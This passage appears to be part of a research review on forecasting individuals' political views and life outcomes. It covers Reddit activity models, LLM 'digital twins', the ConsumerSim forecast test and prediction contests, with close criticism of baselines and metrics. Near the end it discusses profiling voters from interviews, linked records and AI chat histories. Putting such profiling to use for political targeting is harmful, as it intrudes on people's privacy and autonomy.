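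Commenting in forums for conservatives, libertarians and conspiracy theories in 2012 was the strongest sign of later support. People who commented in forums about cooking, atheism or hobby electronics were less likely to be supporters later. The same was true of forums about London, Ireland and British politics, whose users the researchers note were mostly not American. Part of the model's success therefore came from identifying who lived in the United States rather than from forecasting political views.

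People whose comments in r/politics had attracted many downvotes in 2012 were also more likely to join r/The_Donald. Massachs and colleagues point out that their data fit two explanations. Rejection by a mainstream forum might have pushed these people towards Trump, or they might already have held views that its users disliked. If the second is right, the model identified people who already had Trump-like views in 2012 and did not change their minds.

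The label counts someone who voted for Trump but never posted in r/The_Donald as a non-supporter, so some predictions scored as false positives may have been correct. People counted as supporters probably were supporters, since the forum's rules allowed only supporters and others could be removed. The sample is less realistic because it contains only people who were still discussing politics on Reddit four years later.

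There may also be some leakage. The researchers discarded inputs with no statistically significant link to later support, and the paper describes this step as coming before the cross-validation. If they used all 44,924 people in that step, the test data influenced the choice of inputs. With so many people, the effect on the scores would probably be small.

### Brexit, from one period to the next

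In the studies of ISIS, Paris and Trump, each person had only one outcome. Largeron, Mardale and Rizoiu (2021), in *Linking the Dynamics of User Stance to the Structure of Online Discussions*, measured people's positions repeatedly, so they could look for changes. They used 229,619 posts and comments written between November 2015 and April 2019 on Reddit's forum about Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union. They divided these years into 15 periods at major events such as the 2016 referendum. For each person and period, they tried to forecast whether the person would be for Brexit, against it or neutral in the next period.

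Nobody had asked these people for their views, so the researchers inferred them with a text classifier. They trained it on the 10% of Twitter users who had used the most pro-Brexit hashtags relative to anti-Brexit ones and the 10% at the opposite end. They then applied it to everything a person had written on the forum in each period. They labeled the person pro-Brexit if the classifier gave a probability of supporting Brexit above 75%, anti-Brexit if it was below 25%, and neutral if it was in between.

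The classifier was 89% accurate on Twitter users held back for testing, but those users also came from the two extremes. The paper reports no check on Reddit users. The "neutral" label is especially doubtful because it means that the classifier was unsure. A person who moved from neutral to pro-Brexit may have written more, or more clearly, without changing their views.

These errors can make people appear to change their views when they haven't. If the classifier were right 89% of the time on Reddit too, and its errors in one period were independent of its errors in the next, about one person in five would appear to change position even if nobody had. The number of false changes might be lower, because people keep their writing habits and the classifier would probably repeat some of its errors. Careless answers caused the same problem in the panel surveys.

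The forecasting models used the person's current label and information about their activity. The most useful information was the mix of positions in the discussions the person joined, which predicted later views better than the 100 most common words on the forum did. The best model reached an F1 of 53.9%, averaged over the three positions, and an accuracy of 65%. That F1 is about 1.6 times the score of random guessing, which would get about 33%, though Largeron and colleagues describe it as double.

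The paper breaks the F1 scores down by current and next position.

| Position now | Against next | Neutral next | For next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Brexit | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Neutral | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| For Brexit | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The model did best on people whose views didn't change. Among those whose views did change, it did best on people who went from neutral to taking a side. The researchers conclude that undecided people's views can be forecast, but the scores of 0.51 and 0.45 depend on how "neutral" is defined.

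They did not report a no-change baseline, although the current label was already among their inputs. The table gives an idea of how such a baseline might have done. If a share $p$ of one group keeps its position, forecasting that everyone in the group will do so has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The no-change forecast scores higher than the model's 0.68 for people against Brexit if more than about 52% of them kept their position. The thresholds are 45% for neutral people and 42% for supporters of Brexit. The paper doesn't give the actual shares, but they may well have been higher. In that case, the no-change forecast would have beaten the model on people who kept their position and scored zero on those who changed. Whether the model was better overall would depend on how many people changed, and on how many of those changes were real.

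Two features of the test may also have made the model look better at forecasting than it is. The paper describes no rule for keeping all of one person's periods in the same cross-validation fold, so the model may have trained on some of the people it was tested on. It also mentions no separation by date, so the training data may include later periods than the test data. The length of the forecast varied too, with one period lasting more than a year and another only ten days.

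### Forecasting whether an argument will change someone's mind

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people award badges to whoever changes their mind, comes closest to recording changes of view as they happen. Freeborn and colleagues used 3,051 opinions from the forum, and the discussions that followed, to forecast these badges. Each version of Llama reasoned step by step and rated how likely the poster was to change their opinion, from 1 to 10. The researchers converted these ratings to evenly spaced probabilities, from 0% for a rating of 1 to 100% for a rating of 10. The rescaled forecasts were slightly worse than the reference forecast.

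Before rescaling, the forecasts were much worse, with Brier skill scores of −0.350 for the larger model and −0.222 for the smaller one. Most of that shortfall therefore came from poorly calibrated probabilities, which a forecaster can correct with a small number of known outcomes. Even after rescaling, the larger model was no better than the smaller one, which scored −0.022.

The researchers then used a language model to sort the replies by style of argument, and adding these labels improved the forecasts. Conceding a point (a weight of +0.86) and showing empathy (+0.39) were associated with a higher chance of a badge. Changing the subject (−0.48), attacking the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and, more weakly, using logic and evidence (−0.16) were associated with a lower chance.

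These weights don't show that conceding a point persuades people. Someone may concede a point because the poster is already being reasonable. The labels also come from a language model with limited human checking, and the "logic and evidence" label covers both good and bad arguments.

Changes of mind are easier to find on this forum than in most places because its users arrive willing to be persuaded. A badge can mark anything from a small qualification to a full reversal, and it records only what the poster conceded in that discussion. The panel surveys suggest that many changes in people's answers don't last, and nobody asked these posters what they thought a year later.

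Llama 3.1's training data may also have included some of the discussions and badges, since other researchers had released the collection in 2016, eight years before Meta published the model. If so, the models failed to beat a constant guess even with some of the test answers in the training data.

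## Language-model simulations of individual people

To create a digital twin, researchers give a language model one real person's data and ask it to answer questions as that person would, including questions the person has never been asked. This doesn't require training a separate model for each question on people whose later positions the researchers already know, as the studies of old posts did. If twins were accurate enough, a campaign could interview a voter once and then question the twin for years.

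### How researchers build and score a twin

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person first talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked a fixed set of questions about their life and their views on society and generated its own follow-up questions. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and several other questionnaires, then again two weeks later.

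Each prompt to a twin contained the person's data, an instruction to imitate that person, and up to four survey questions. Depending on the twin, the data was only a demographic profile, the interview, the person's other survey answers, or both the interview and the survey answers. The researchers always withheld the answer the twin had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that closely matched something the interviewer had asked.

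A twin can't be expected to match people more closely than they match themselves, or so the reasoning goes. After two weeks, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this figure, the person's test-retest consistency:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the twin matches}}{\text{share of their own answers that the person repeats}}$$

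Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, quote the results from an earlier version of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o: 0.83 for twins built from interviews, 0.86 for those built from interviews and surveys, and 0.74 for those built from demographics alone. Park and colleagues have rerun the twins with a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and now report the undivided accuracy. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

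| Method | Accuracy | Divided by test-retest consistency | Share of the gap closed between the commonest answer and 79.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 | below zero |
| Commonest answer for everybody | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin, demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin, interview only | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

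Giving every person the commonest answer already scores 0.75, so a normalized accuracy of 0.74 from demographics says almost nothing about the individual. The last column is a fairer guide. It shows that age, race, party and similar facts were nearly useless, while the interview closed half of the gap and the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds. (The commonest answers came from the participants themselves, which flatters that baseline slightly. On the 132 questions shared with the public 2022 survey, its commonest answers were right 56.3% of the time.)

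Test-retest consistency is also not a true upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a person would say "agree" 80% of the time and "disagree" 20% of the time, each time they were asked. Two of their answers would match in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases, but a twin that always said "agree" would match 80% of them. A perfect twin could therefore score above 1, so a score of 0.92 does not mean that only 8% of the possible improvement is left. People may also remember their earlier answers after two weeks, which would raise measured consistency and so lower the score.

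When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript, the simulations' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Simulations based on short bullet-point summaries were nearly as accurate as those based on the full text. The information in the answers mattered far more than the person's way of speaking. By the researchers' count, participants directly answered about one in ten survey questions during their interviews and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

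Decision trees trained on other participants' survey answers reached 72.6%, practically the same as the best twin, so the task did not require a language model. But a twin doesn't need other people's answers to the target question, which is an advantage when the question is new.

Extra data did not improve predictions of people's choices in economic games played for real money. Language-model twins built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for twins built from demographics and 0.28 for guessing the average. What people say about themselves seems to predict their other survey answers much better than their behavior with money at stake.

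Three members of the team founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, after designing the study and collecting the data. The team shares the questionnaire answers with other academics but has not released the interviews.

### Why a larger test found so little

The other well-known set of twins comes from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins matched about 72% of the withheld answers, which is 88% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again. That first test did not compare these twins with ones built from demographics alone.

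Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to news consumption, and 1,784 did. They registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance. Because the studies were new, their results could not have been in the training data of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model behind the twins.

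Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order on each question.

| Data given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
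| None, GPT-4.1 answers without a profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Simulations based on hundreds of answers about a person were 0.002 more accurate than those based on 14 basic facts, a difference that could easily be chance, but the correlation between simulated and real answers was about a third higher. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations based on the basic facts might rate both people 3. Simulations based on the hundreds of answers might rate them 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still one point off for each person.

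The arithmetic also leaves little room for accuracy to improve. If estimates have a correlation of $r$ with the true answers, using them as well as possible shrinks the typical error, compared with giving everyone the average, by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

For $r = 0.145$ the factor is 0.989 and for $r = 0.197$ it is 0.980, so the extra data should reduce errors by about 0.9%. The average error was about a quarter of the scale, so the expected gain is roughly 0.002. The close match with the observed gain is partly luck, since the formula assumes bell-curved answers and well-scaled estimates. But the calculation shows that at such low correlations, better information about individuals hardly improves accuracy.

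Under the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins would rank two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% for demographic twins.

#### How both results can be true

Demographics added about one percentage point to accuracy in both studies. The studies differ on whether rich data adds much more. The choice of questions probably explains most of that difference, because a twin can only use information relevant to the question. The General Social Survey asks about religion, family, work and social issues, which the interviewer and the other survey questions also covered. Many of the outcomes that Peng and colleagues tested, such as how people react to algorithmic hiring, have no obvious link to a person's answers on a personality test.

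More capable models do not seem to raise the correlation. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off.

The studies also calculated correlations differently. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team originally calculated them across questions for each person. Almost everyone rates the same things highly and the same things poorly, so a twin that gives the same typical answers for everybody will do well on this measure without any information about the person. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which is the right method for finding out which voters support a policy. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both for Twin-2K-500 with newer models. Correlations within a person were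 medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

#### Twins from an ordinary household survey

Kinzinger and Hartmann used language models to simulate 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey not designed for this purpose. They used only the 2023 wave. Each simulation drew on up to 766 of the person's answers to predict 183 others. The researchers tried 60 combinations of model, amount of data and way of presenting it.

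Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, with a correlation of 0.502, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590, with an accuracy of 76.7%. The highest accuracy and correlation are both slightly inflated because they were picked from 60 combinations using the test questions themselves. Richer personal data improved accuracy here. In one setup, Qwen 3 scored about 65% with no personal data, 70.6% with demographics and 76.2% with all the data.

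These results are weak evidence about political views. Only about seven of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Most were about things like migration history, housing, work and income, where one answer often implies another. The researchers also split the questions at random, so a twin asked about one aspect of a person's job had probably seen answers about others. The high correlation shows that twins can predict answers well when they have closely related information, as in the American studies.

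### Results on political questions

No study reports a digital twin's accuracy on political questions in a way that can be compared directly with other studies, but several give partial results.

In the 19 preregistered studies, correlations were lower on political outcomes than on others. Accuracy was higher for people with moderate political views than for those at either end, whereas on Twitter moderates were the hardest to classify. The scoring explains the difference. The twins tended to give cautious answers, which varied less than the real answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A cautious answer is always close to a moderate's, so a twin scores well on moderates without having learned anything about them.

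Park and colleagues measured how closely people's attitudes followed their ideology. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among demographic twins and 0.38 among twins with interviews and surveys. The demographic twin of a mildly conservative person gave conservative answers to nearly everything. Adding interviews and surveys removed more than half of this exaggeration. It also narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, the same as the gap in the participants' own consistency. On the 92 questions most related to ideology, the twins showed almost no overall lean to the left or right.

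The exaggerated party loyalty is a serious problem for forecasting. The swing-voter model described earlier worked partly by finding people whose policy views clashed with their party, and demographic twins don't reproduce those clashes. Newer models still have this problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tested simulated people, each given only a demographic and partisan profile, on three American political surveys. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people. The most extreme result came from the strongest model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

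Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found across 13 studies that digital twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which individuals differed from the average. The team thought twins might do better when a question was closely tied to something in the profile, so one of the studies covered how Democrats and Republicans believe the other side sees them, where party should matter a great deal. Newer models and richer profiles helped on some measures, but not reliably. The team points out that a good match on averages is no evidence that any twin resembles its person, because randomly shuffling the twins' answers among people would leave every average unchanged.

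Even the averages are unreliable on less familiar topics. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with Verasight, a survey company that would benefit if human respondents remained necessary. Still, this pattern would be expected if the models had learned the usual results for frequently polled questions from published polls. Pew Research Center has also reported that AI estimates tend to represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and to understate disagreement.

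### Filling in answers and forecasting them

In most of these tests, a twin predicts an answer that the person gave at about the same time as the data used to build the twin, so the tests measure inference rather than forecasting. Park and colleagues also checked their twins against answers from two weeks later, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But few real opinions change in two weeks, so this shows only that the ranking did not depend on one day's answers.

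Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained small language models on answers that 68,846 Americans gave to the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. The best model predicted answers that individuals had skipped with an AUC of 0.866. The AUC was 0.860 for questions missing for a whole year and 0.733 for questions nobody had ever answered.

The missing-year test looks most like a forecast, but the model could learn from surveys taken before and after the missing year, and the survey mostly interviews new people each time. A real forecast is often closer to the never-asked case, because it can involve questions that nobody has answered yet. Before November 2015, for instance, nobody had answered a question about the Paris attacks. The language models in that study are now very old, and stronger ones would probably narrow the gap between the two tests.

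*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to forecasting. The study used a Dutch panel that surveys the same households repeatedly. It built digital twins of panel members from their answers before 2023 and tested the twins on the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. In the main repeated surveys, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 47.8% of the time with no personal data, 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, and up to 53.1% with both background facts and past answers. The best result from any model was 53.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash.

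Using several years of a person's answers improved accuracy by only two or three percentage points over using their background facts. The language-model twins matched the overall distribution of answers most closely on topics that included politics and values, but that result describes the Dutch public as a whole rather than individuals. The twins did worst with people who gave unusual answers.

The study also did not compare the twins with a forecast that simply repeats each person's previous answer, which the panel evidence suggests would be hard to beat. The surveys in this test repeat many of the same questions, but the study gave the twins only answers to other, one-off surveys, not the person's earlier answers to the same questions. It therefore tests whether twins can estimate a later answer, but not whether they can predict who will change.

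Zhang and Ma tested whether twins take account of time. Using a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, they gave some twins the date, some the state of the pandemic and some information about current events. Accuracy barely changed; for DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, it stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. The models usually recognized the dates and events they were given, but this didn't improve their answers. If a twin's answers don't depend on the date, it is effectively forecasting that nothing will change.

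### A forecast test registered in advance

The best test of whether twins can predict change concerns consumer confidence. ConsumerSim, the system in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, simulates how people's views of the economy respond to news. Its creators surveyed American adults on 25 September, 23 October and 20 November 2026, after the model's training data ended. They preregistered the main outcome, the change in each person's score on five standard questions about their own finances and the economy between the first and third surveys. Of the 1,999 people who took the first survey, 1,034 answered all five questions every time.

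Each simulated person started with the real person's first answers, demographics and economic circumstances, such as whether they owned shares. The model then compared two summaries of economic data and news, one from the start of a four-week period and one from the end, without labels showing which was which. For each question, it output which summary implied a better outlook for that person and whether the difference was large, small or absent. A fixed rule set the probability of changing the answer at 30% for a large difference, 2.25% for a small one and zero otherwise, then scaled it by how much simulated people of the same party and income group agreed. The simulation therefore kept the original answer in most cases.

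That caution was realistic. On each question, between 68% and 85% of the real participants gave exactly the same answer four weeks later.

#### Three baselines

The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in forecasting each person's eight-week change, in points on the confidence index.

| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| No change | 29.10 |
| ConsumerSim | 27.72 |
| Mean reversion (extreme scores drift back) | 25.14 |

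ConsumerSim had about 5% lower error than the no-change baseline. The mean-reversion model, which uses neither news nor a language model, had nearly 14% lower error than the baseline. It relies on people's tendency to drift back to their usual positions, which Kiley and Vaisey found for most attitudes.

The comparison is a little unfair to ConsumerSim. The researchers fitted the mean-reversion model to the actual changes of other people in the panel, so it also learned which way confidence had moved overall, which nobody could have known in September. However, a forecaster could and should have estimated the usual drift back toward the average from an earlier panel.

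To separate skill at predicting individuals from this drift, the researchers held each person's starting score fixed and correlated the predicted changes with the real ones. The correlation was 0.089. The real pairing of predictions with people also did better than 999 of 1,000 placebo runs, which shuffled the predictions among people with similar starting scores. The predictions therefore contained some information specific to the people they were made for, but very little. A correlation of 0.089 accounts for 0.8% of the remaining variation, and adding that much information to the mean-reversion forecast would reduce its error from 25.14 to only about 25.04.

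Even this small signal may mostly reflect group differences. The shuffle mixed people of different parties, so a crude rule that Democrats would become more confident and Republicans less could also have beaten it. Democrats won control of Congress between the second and third surveys, and their confidence rose by 11.2 points relative to that of Republicans. ConsumerSim predicted the right direction but a gap of 18.3 points, about 60% too large. The other simulations also exaggerate party differences. ConsumerSim did very well on group averages. Across 14 comparisons between groups, such as shareholders and other people, its predicted changes correlated at 0.93 with the real ones, or 0.77 without the three comparisons that involved party.

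The correlation for individuals was effectively zero (0.005) in the quiet weeks before the election and rose to 0.059 in the period that included the election and a fall in share prices. It was about 0.11 among people who followed economic news at least weekly, and absent among those who followed it less often. These patterns make sense if the simulation works by tracing how news reaches people.

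But the simulation's forecast of the November answers used headlines and economic data published up to the November survey. Someone forecasting in September would first have had to predict the election result and the fall in share prices. The test shows that the system can partly predict how known events will affect people, which is easier than forecasting their views eight weeks ahead.

Adding traits such as optimism and financial satisfaction to the simulated people lowered the correlation from 0.089 to 0.040. Adding the same traits to a conventional regression trained on the real changes raised its correlation from 0.034 to 0.168, so the traits contained useful information that the language model did not use well.

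#### How far this applies to politics

Economic confidence is partly political, as the effect of the election shows. Its closest political equivalent is probably approval of a president or government, which also responds to events. A similar system might forecast such views slightly better than the no-change baseline, mainly just after important events.

ConsumerSim's result probably doesn't carry over to party identification or votes. Far fewer people change party in eight weeks than change their minds about the economy, so the no-change baseline would be right for nearly everyone and ConsumerSim's small signal would have very few changes to predict. The mean-reversion result is the most useful part for forecasting policy opinions. It suggests that averaging several past answers, which the panel survey evidence supports, would help a forecaster more than simulating a reaction to the news.

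The design would carry over well, but no one has yet published a comparable test of twins on political views.

### Changes of opinion that never happened

A simulated person can also appear to change their mind when nothing has changed. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* tested this with a survey in which real people answered 14 questions on political issues, such as taxes and climate policy, and most answered them again ten days later. The real respondents switched between support and opposition in 8.1% of cases. Simulated people based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, depending on how the researchers wrote the profiles and adjusted the answers.

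No time passed for the simulated people, and they received no news. The changes came from the way language models produce answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a simulation usually draws one at random. If the model gives a person a 90% chance of supporting a policy, two separate draws will disagree in

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$$

of cases. To match the real rate of 8.1%, the model would need to be about 96% sure of the side. Somebody who asked the simulated people the same questions twice and took the difference for a trend would find about twice as much change as in the real public.

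Making the model's answers less random, which the researchers call sharpening, solves this problem but worsens another. Sharpened simulations based on party and demographics become more rigid, with each party's supporters giving nearly the same set of answers, because the randomness had been hiding the exaggerated party loyalty in the simulations. The researchers addressed this by giving each simulated person a few fixed quirks, such as being more conservative on taxes than most people who share their politics. These simulated people crossed the midpoint in 7.4% of cases, close to the real rate. Because the researchers assigned the quirks at random and not from anyone's real answers, the method makes a simulated public more lifelike but does not make any simulated person a closer match to a particular real person.

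With Gemma 4, nearly all the simulated people changed sides less often than real ones, and those with assigned quirks did so in only 0.4% of cases. Depending on the model, the same survey would therefore show a public that keeps changing sides or one that almost never does. Neither model's rate measures how often real people change sides.

These simulated people had short profiles, and digital twins built from long interviews might give more consistent answers. But when any twin's answer for next year differs from its answer for today, researchers first need to check how often its answers differ when the date stays the same. Using the model's probabilities, or averaging many sampled answers, removes most of this noise.

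## Prediction contests and how far stronger models could go

When one team predicts people's futures badly, its methods may be poor. A prediction contest makes that explanation less likely, because many teams work on the same data and the organizers score them on outcomes the teams have not seen. The contests below concern life outcomes such as school grades and births, not political views, but they involve the similar task of predicting from detailed records what will be true of a person years later.

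### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe a contest they ran, in which 160 teams predicted six outcomes for families when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined a training program. The data came from a study that follows children born in large American cities around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, the teams had 12,942 variables from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age 9.

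The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average. The organizers compared the entries with a regression that used only four inputs: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome (or something close to it) at age 9. The regression was only slightly less accurate than the best entries and beat many of the others.

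The method seems to have mattered little. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. Every team did badly on the same few families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as very high or very low grades.

The contest was also easier than a real forecast. Teams trained their models on the age-15 outcomes of half the families and predicted the outcomes of other families. Someone forecasting when the children were 9 would have had no age-15 outcomes to learn from.

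In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, in case the six were an unlucky choice. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-input regression was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model predicted no better than the average outcome value would.

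Some of the results resemble those from panel surveys of attitudes. Scales that combine several questions were more predictable than other outcomes (a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02), and facts about parents were more predictable than facts about teenagers (0.11 against 0.02). The few outcomes with an R² above 0.5 were mostly lasting ones, such as the parents' marriage, household income and the child's height.

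Height also shows how a weak comparison can make a complex model look impressive. The best model had an R² of 0.62, against 0.33 for a regression on the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the regression, its R² also reached 0.62. In political forecasting, the equivalent input is the person's previous answer, which several of the studies described earlier left out of their comparisons.

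### Larger datasets

A few thousand families may be too few for complex methods to learn from. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, had official records on all of Denmark's roughly 6 million people. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It processes a person's jobs, income, moves and diagnoses from 2008 to 2015 as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes words.

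Savcisens and colleagues used life2vec, a model trained on Danish health and work records, to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the methods they compared it with. It also estimated people's answers to four personality questions, but clearly beat an older type of neural network on only two. The researchers concluded that detailed data makes accurate predictions about individuals possible, contrary to the Fragile Families result. But an 11% gain is modest, the records contain no opinions, and death is a favorable case because health records often contain early signs of illness.

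*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in the Netherlands that compared this approach with simpler ones. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained models on survey answers from 987 people, and others used official records of about 4 million people. A version of life2vec and a language model trained further on life histories written as text both had an F1 score of 0.57, while a conventional ensemble of decision trees scored 0.59.

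The best model based on official records had an F1 score three times that of a regression on basic demographics, which scored 0.19. However, the regression flagged only people whose predicted probability of having a child was above 50%, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1. About 15% of the people had a child, so flagging everybody would have scored 0.26.

The survey allows a fairer comparison because it asked people whether and when they planned to have children. A regression on that one question had an F1 score of 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. The best entry scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the best survey model still did at least as well as the best model based on official records.

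A survey of about a thousand people that included the right question was therefore at least as useful as detailed records on millions who were never asked it. The political equivalent of that question is asking people how they intend to vote. Adding more people would not have helped much either, because the best model based on official records hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training cases, and the best survey model beyond about 1,000.

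### Where the errors come from

For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out what the best model had missed. One girl's father had died after the last survey used for the predictions. A boy whose predicted grade average was 3.15 out of 4 had a 1.75, because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Another girl, who did better than predicted, had help from grandparents and an elderly neighbor, which the data did not capture. A fourth child had described herself at age 9 as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, which did not show that their relationship included physical fights.

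Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error is the failure to find the best prediction the data allow. Irreducible error remains even with that best prediction, because people with identical data have different outcomes.

For political views, it helps to split the irreducible part into three. Let $y$ be a person's later answer and $T$ the true view behind it. Let $X$ be the data the forecaster has, $Z$ everything that is true of the person and their circumstances at the time of the forecast, and $f(X)$ the forecast. If the noise in answers is unrelated to everything else, the expected squared error is

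$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(y-T)}_{\text{noise in the answer}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(T \mid Z)]}_{\text{later events}} + \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(E[T \mid Z] \mid X)]}_{\text{unmeasured facts}} + \underbrace{E[(E[T \mid X]-f(X))^2]}_{\text{failure to learn}}$$

The second term is the variation in later views among people who are identical in every respect today. The third is the variation that a forecaster could predict with complete information about the person but not from $X$.

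The earlier panel survey numbers give a rough idea of the sizes. Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.8, true views have a yearly stability of 0.98, and the forecaster uses one present answer to predict the answer ten years later.

| Source of error | Share of the variation in later answers | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the later answer | 20% | Averaging several questions |
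| Later events | 27% | Knowing what will happen |
| Unmeasured facts | 11% | More data about the person |
| Failure to learn | 0% | A stronger model or more training cases |

The forecast accounts for the remaining 43% (the figures are rounded). A stronger model would not improve the forecast in this example, because it is easy to learn how much weight to give a single answer. The example attributes every change of view to later events, but some changes are foreseeable from facts about the person, as the swing-voter model showed, so part of the 27% should be attributed to the unmeasured facts.

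With thousands of inputs, failure to learn becomes a serious problem. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 effects from about 2,000 families. Collecting more data about each person can therefore make learning harder, even though it leaves fewer facts unmeasured.

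Sivak and colleagues estimated how much of the error in the Dutch contest was due to chance by simulating a population in which only age, partnership, plans for children and biological luck decided who had a child. A model given all of these factors except luck had an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 on data like the survey's, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real entry scored 0.76, so luck in conception and pregnancy explains only part of its shortfall from a perfect score. The rest may come from missing data, weak methods or other kinds of chance, such as a couple separating.

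### What stronger models could add

Language models might reduce the failure to learn because their earlier training already gives them a lot of information about people. A conventional model has to learn from a study's data that, for example, a certain job goes with certain opinions. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote the events in panel surveys as short text records and used them to train a language model with 24 billion parameters, relying on its earlier training to make up for the small size of most panels.

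So far, language models have had little advantage where conventional methods have enough examples. Decision trees did slightly better than the language model in the Dutch contest and matched the best digital twins in the study by Park and colleagues. Language models have a clearer advantage on questions that nobody has answered yet, such as support for a candidate who has just entered politics.

Richer text could reduce the error from unmeasured facts, but much longer interviews may add little, because Park and colleagues' twins were nearly as accurate with only a fifth of each transcript. Conversations with AI assistants might add more than extra length alone would, because people discuss money, work and family arguments in them, and the dates would let a model detect a view that is starting to shift. None of the studies described so far used them. Since even perfect knowledge of someone's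 present view adds little to a ten-year forecast, chat histories would probably help most in finding people whose views are about to change.

AI agents could also link records that are now scattered across many websites and databases. In the Dutch contest, Sivak and colleagues added predictions based on official records to the best survey model, which raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. This suggests that linking records has a limited benefit, though the estimate is uncertain because the test set contained fewer than 400 people.

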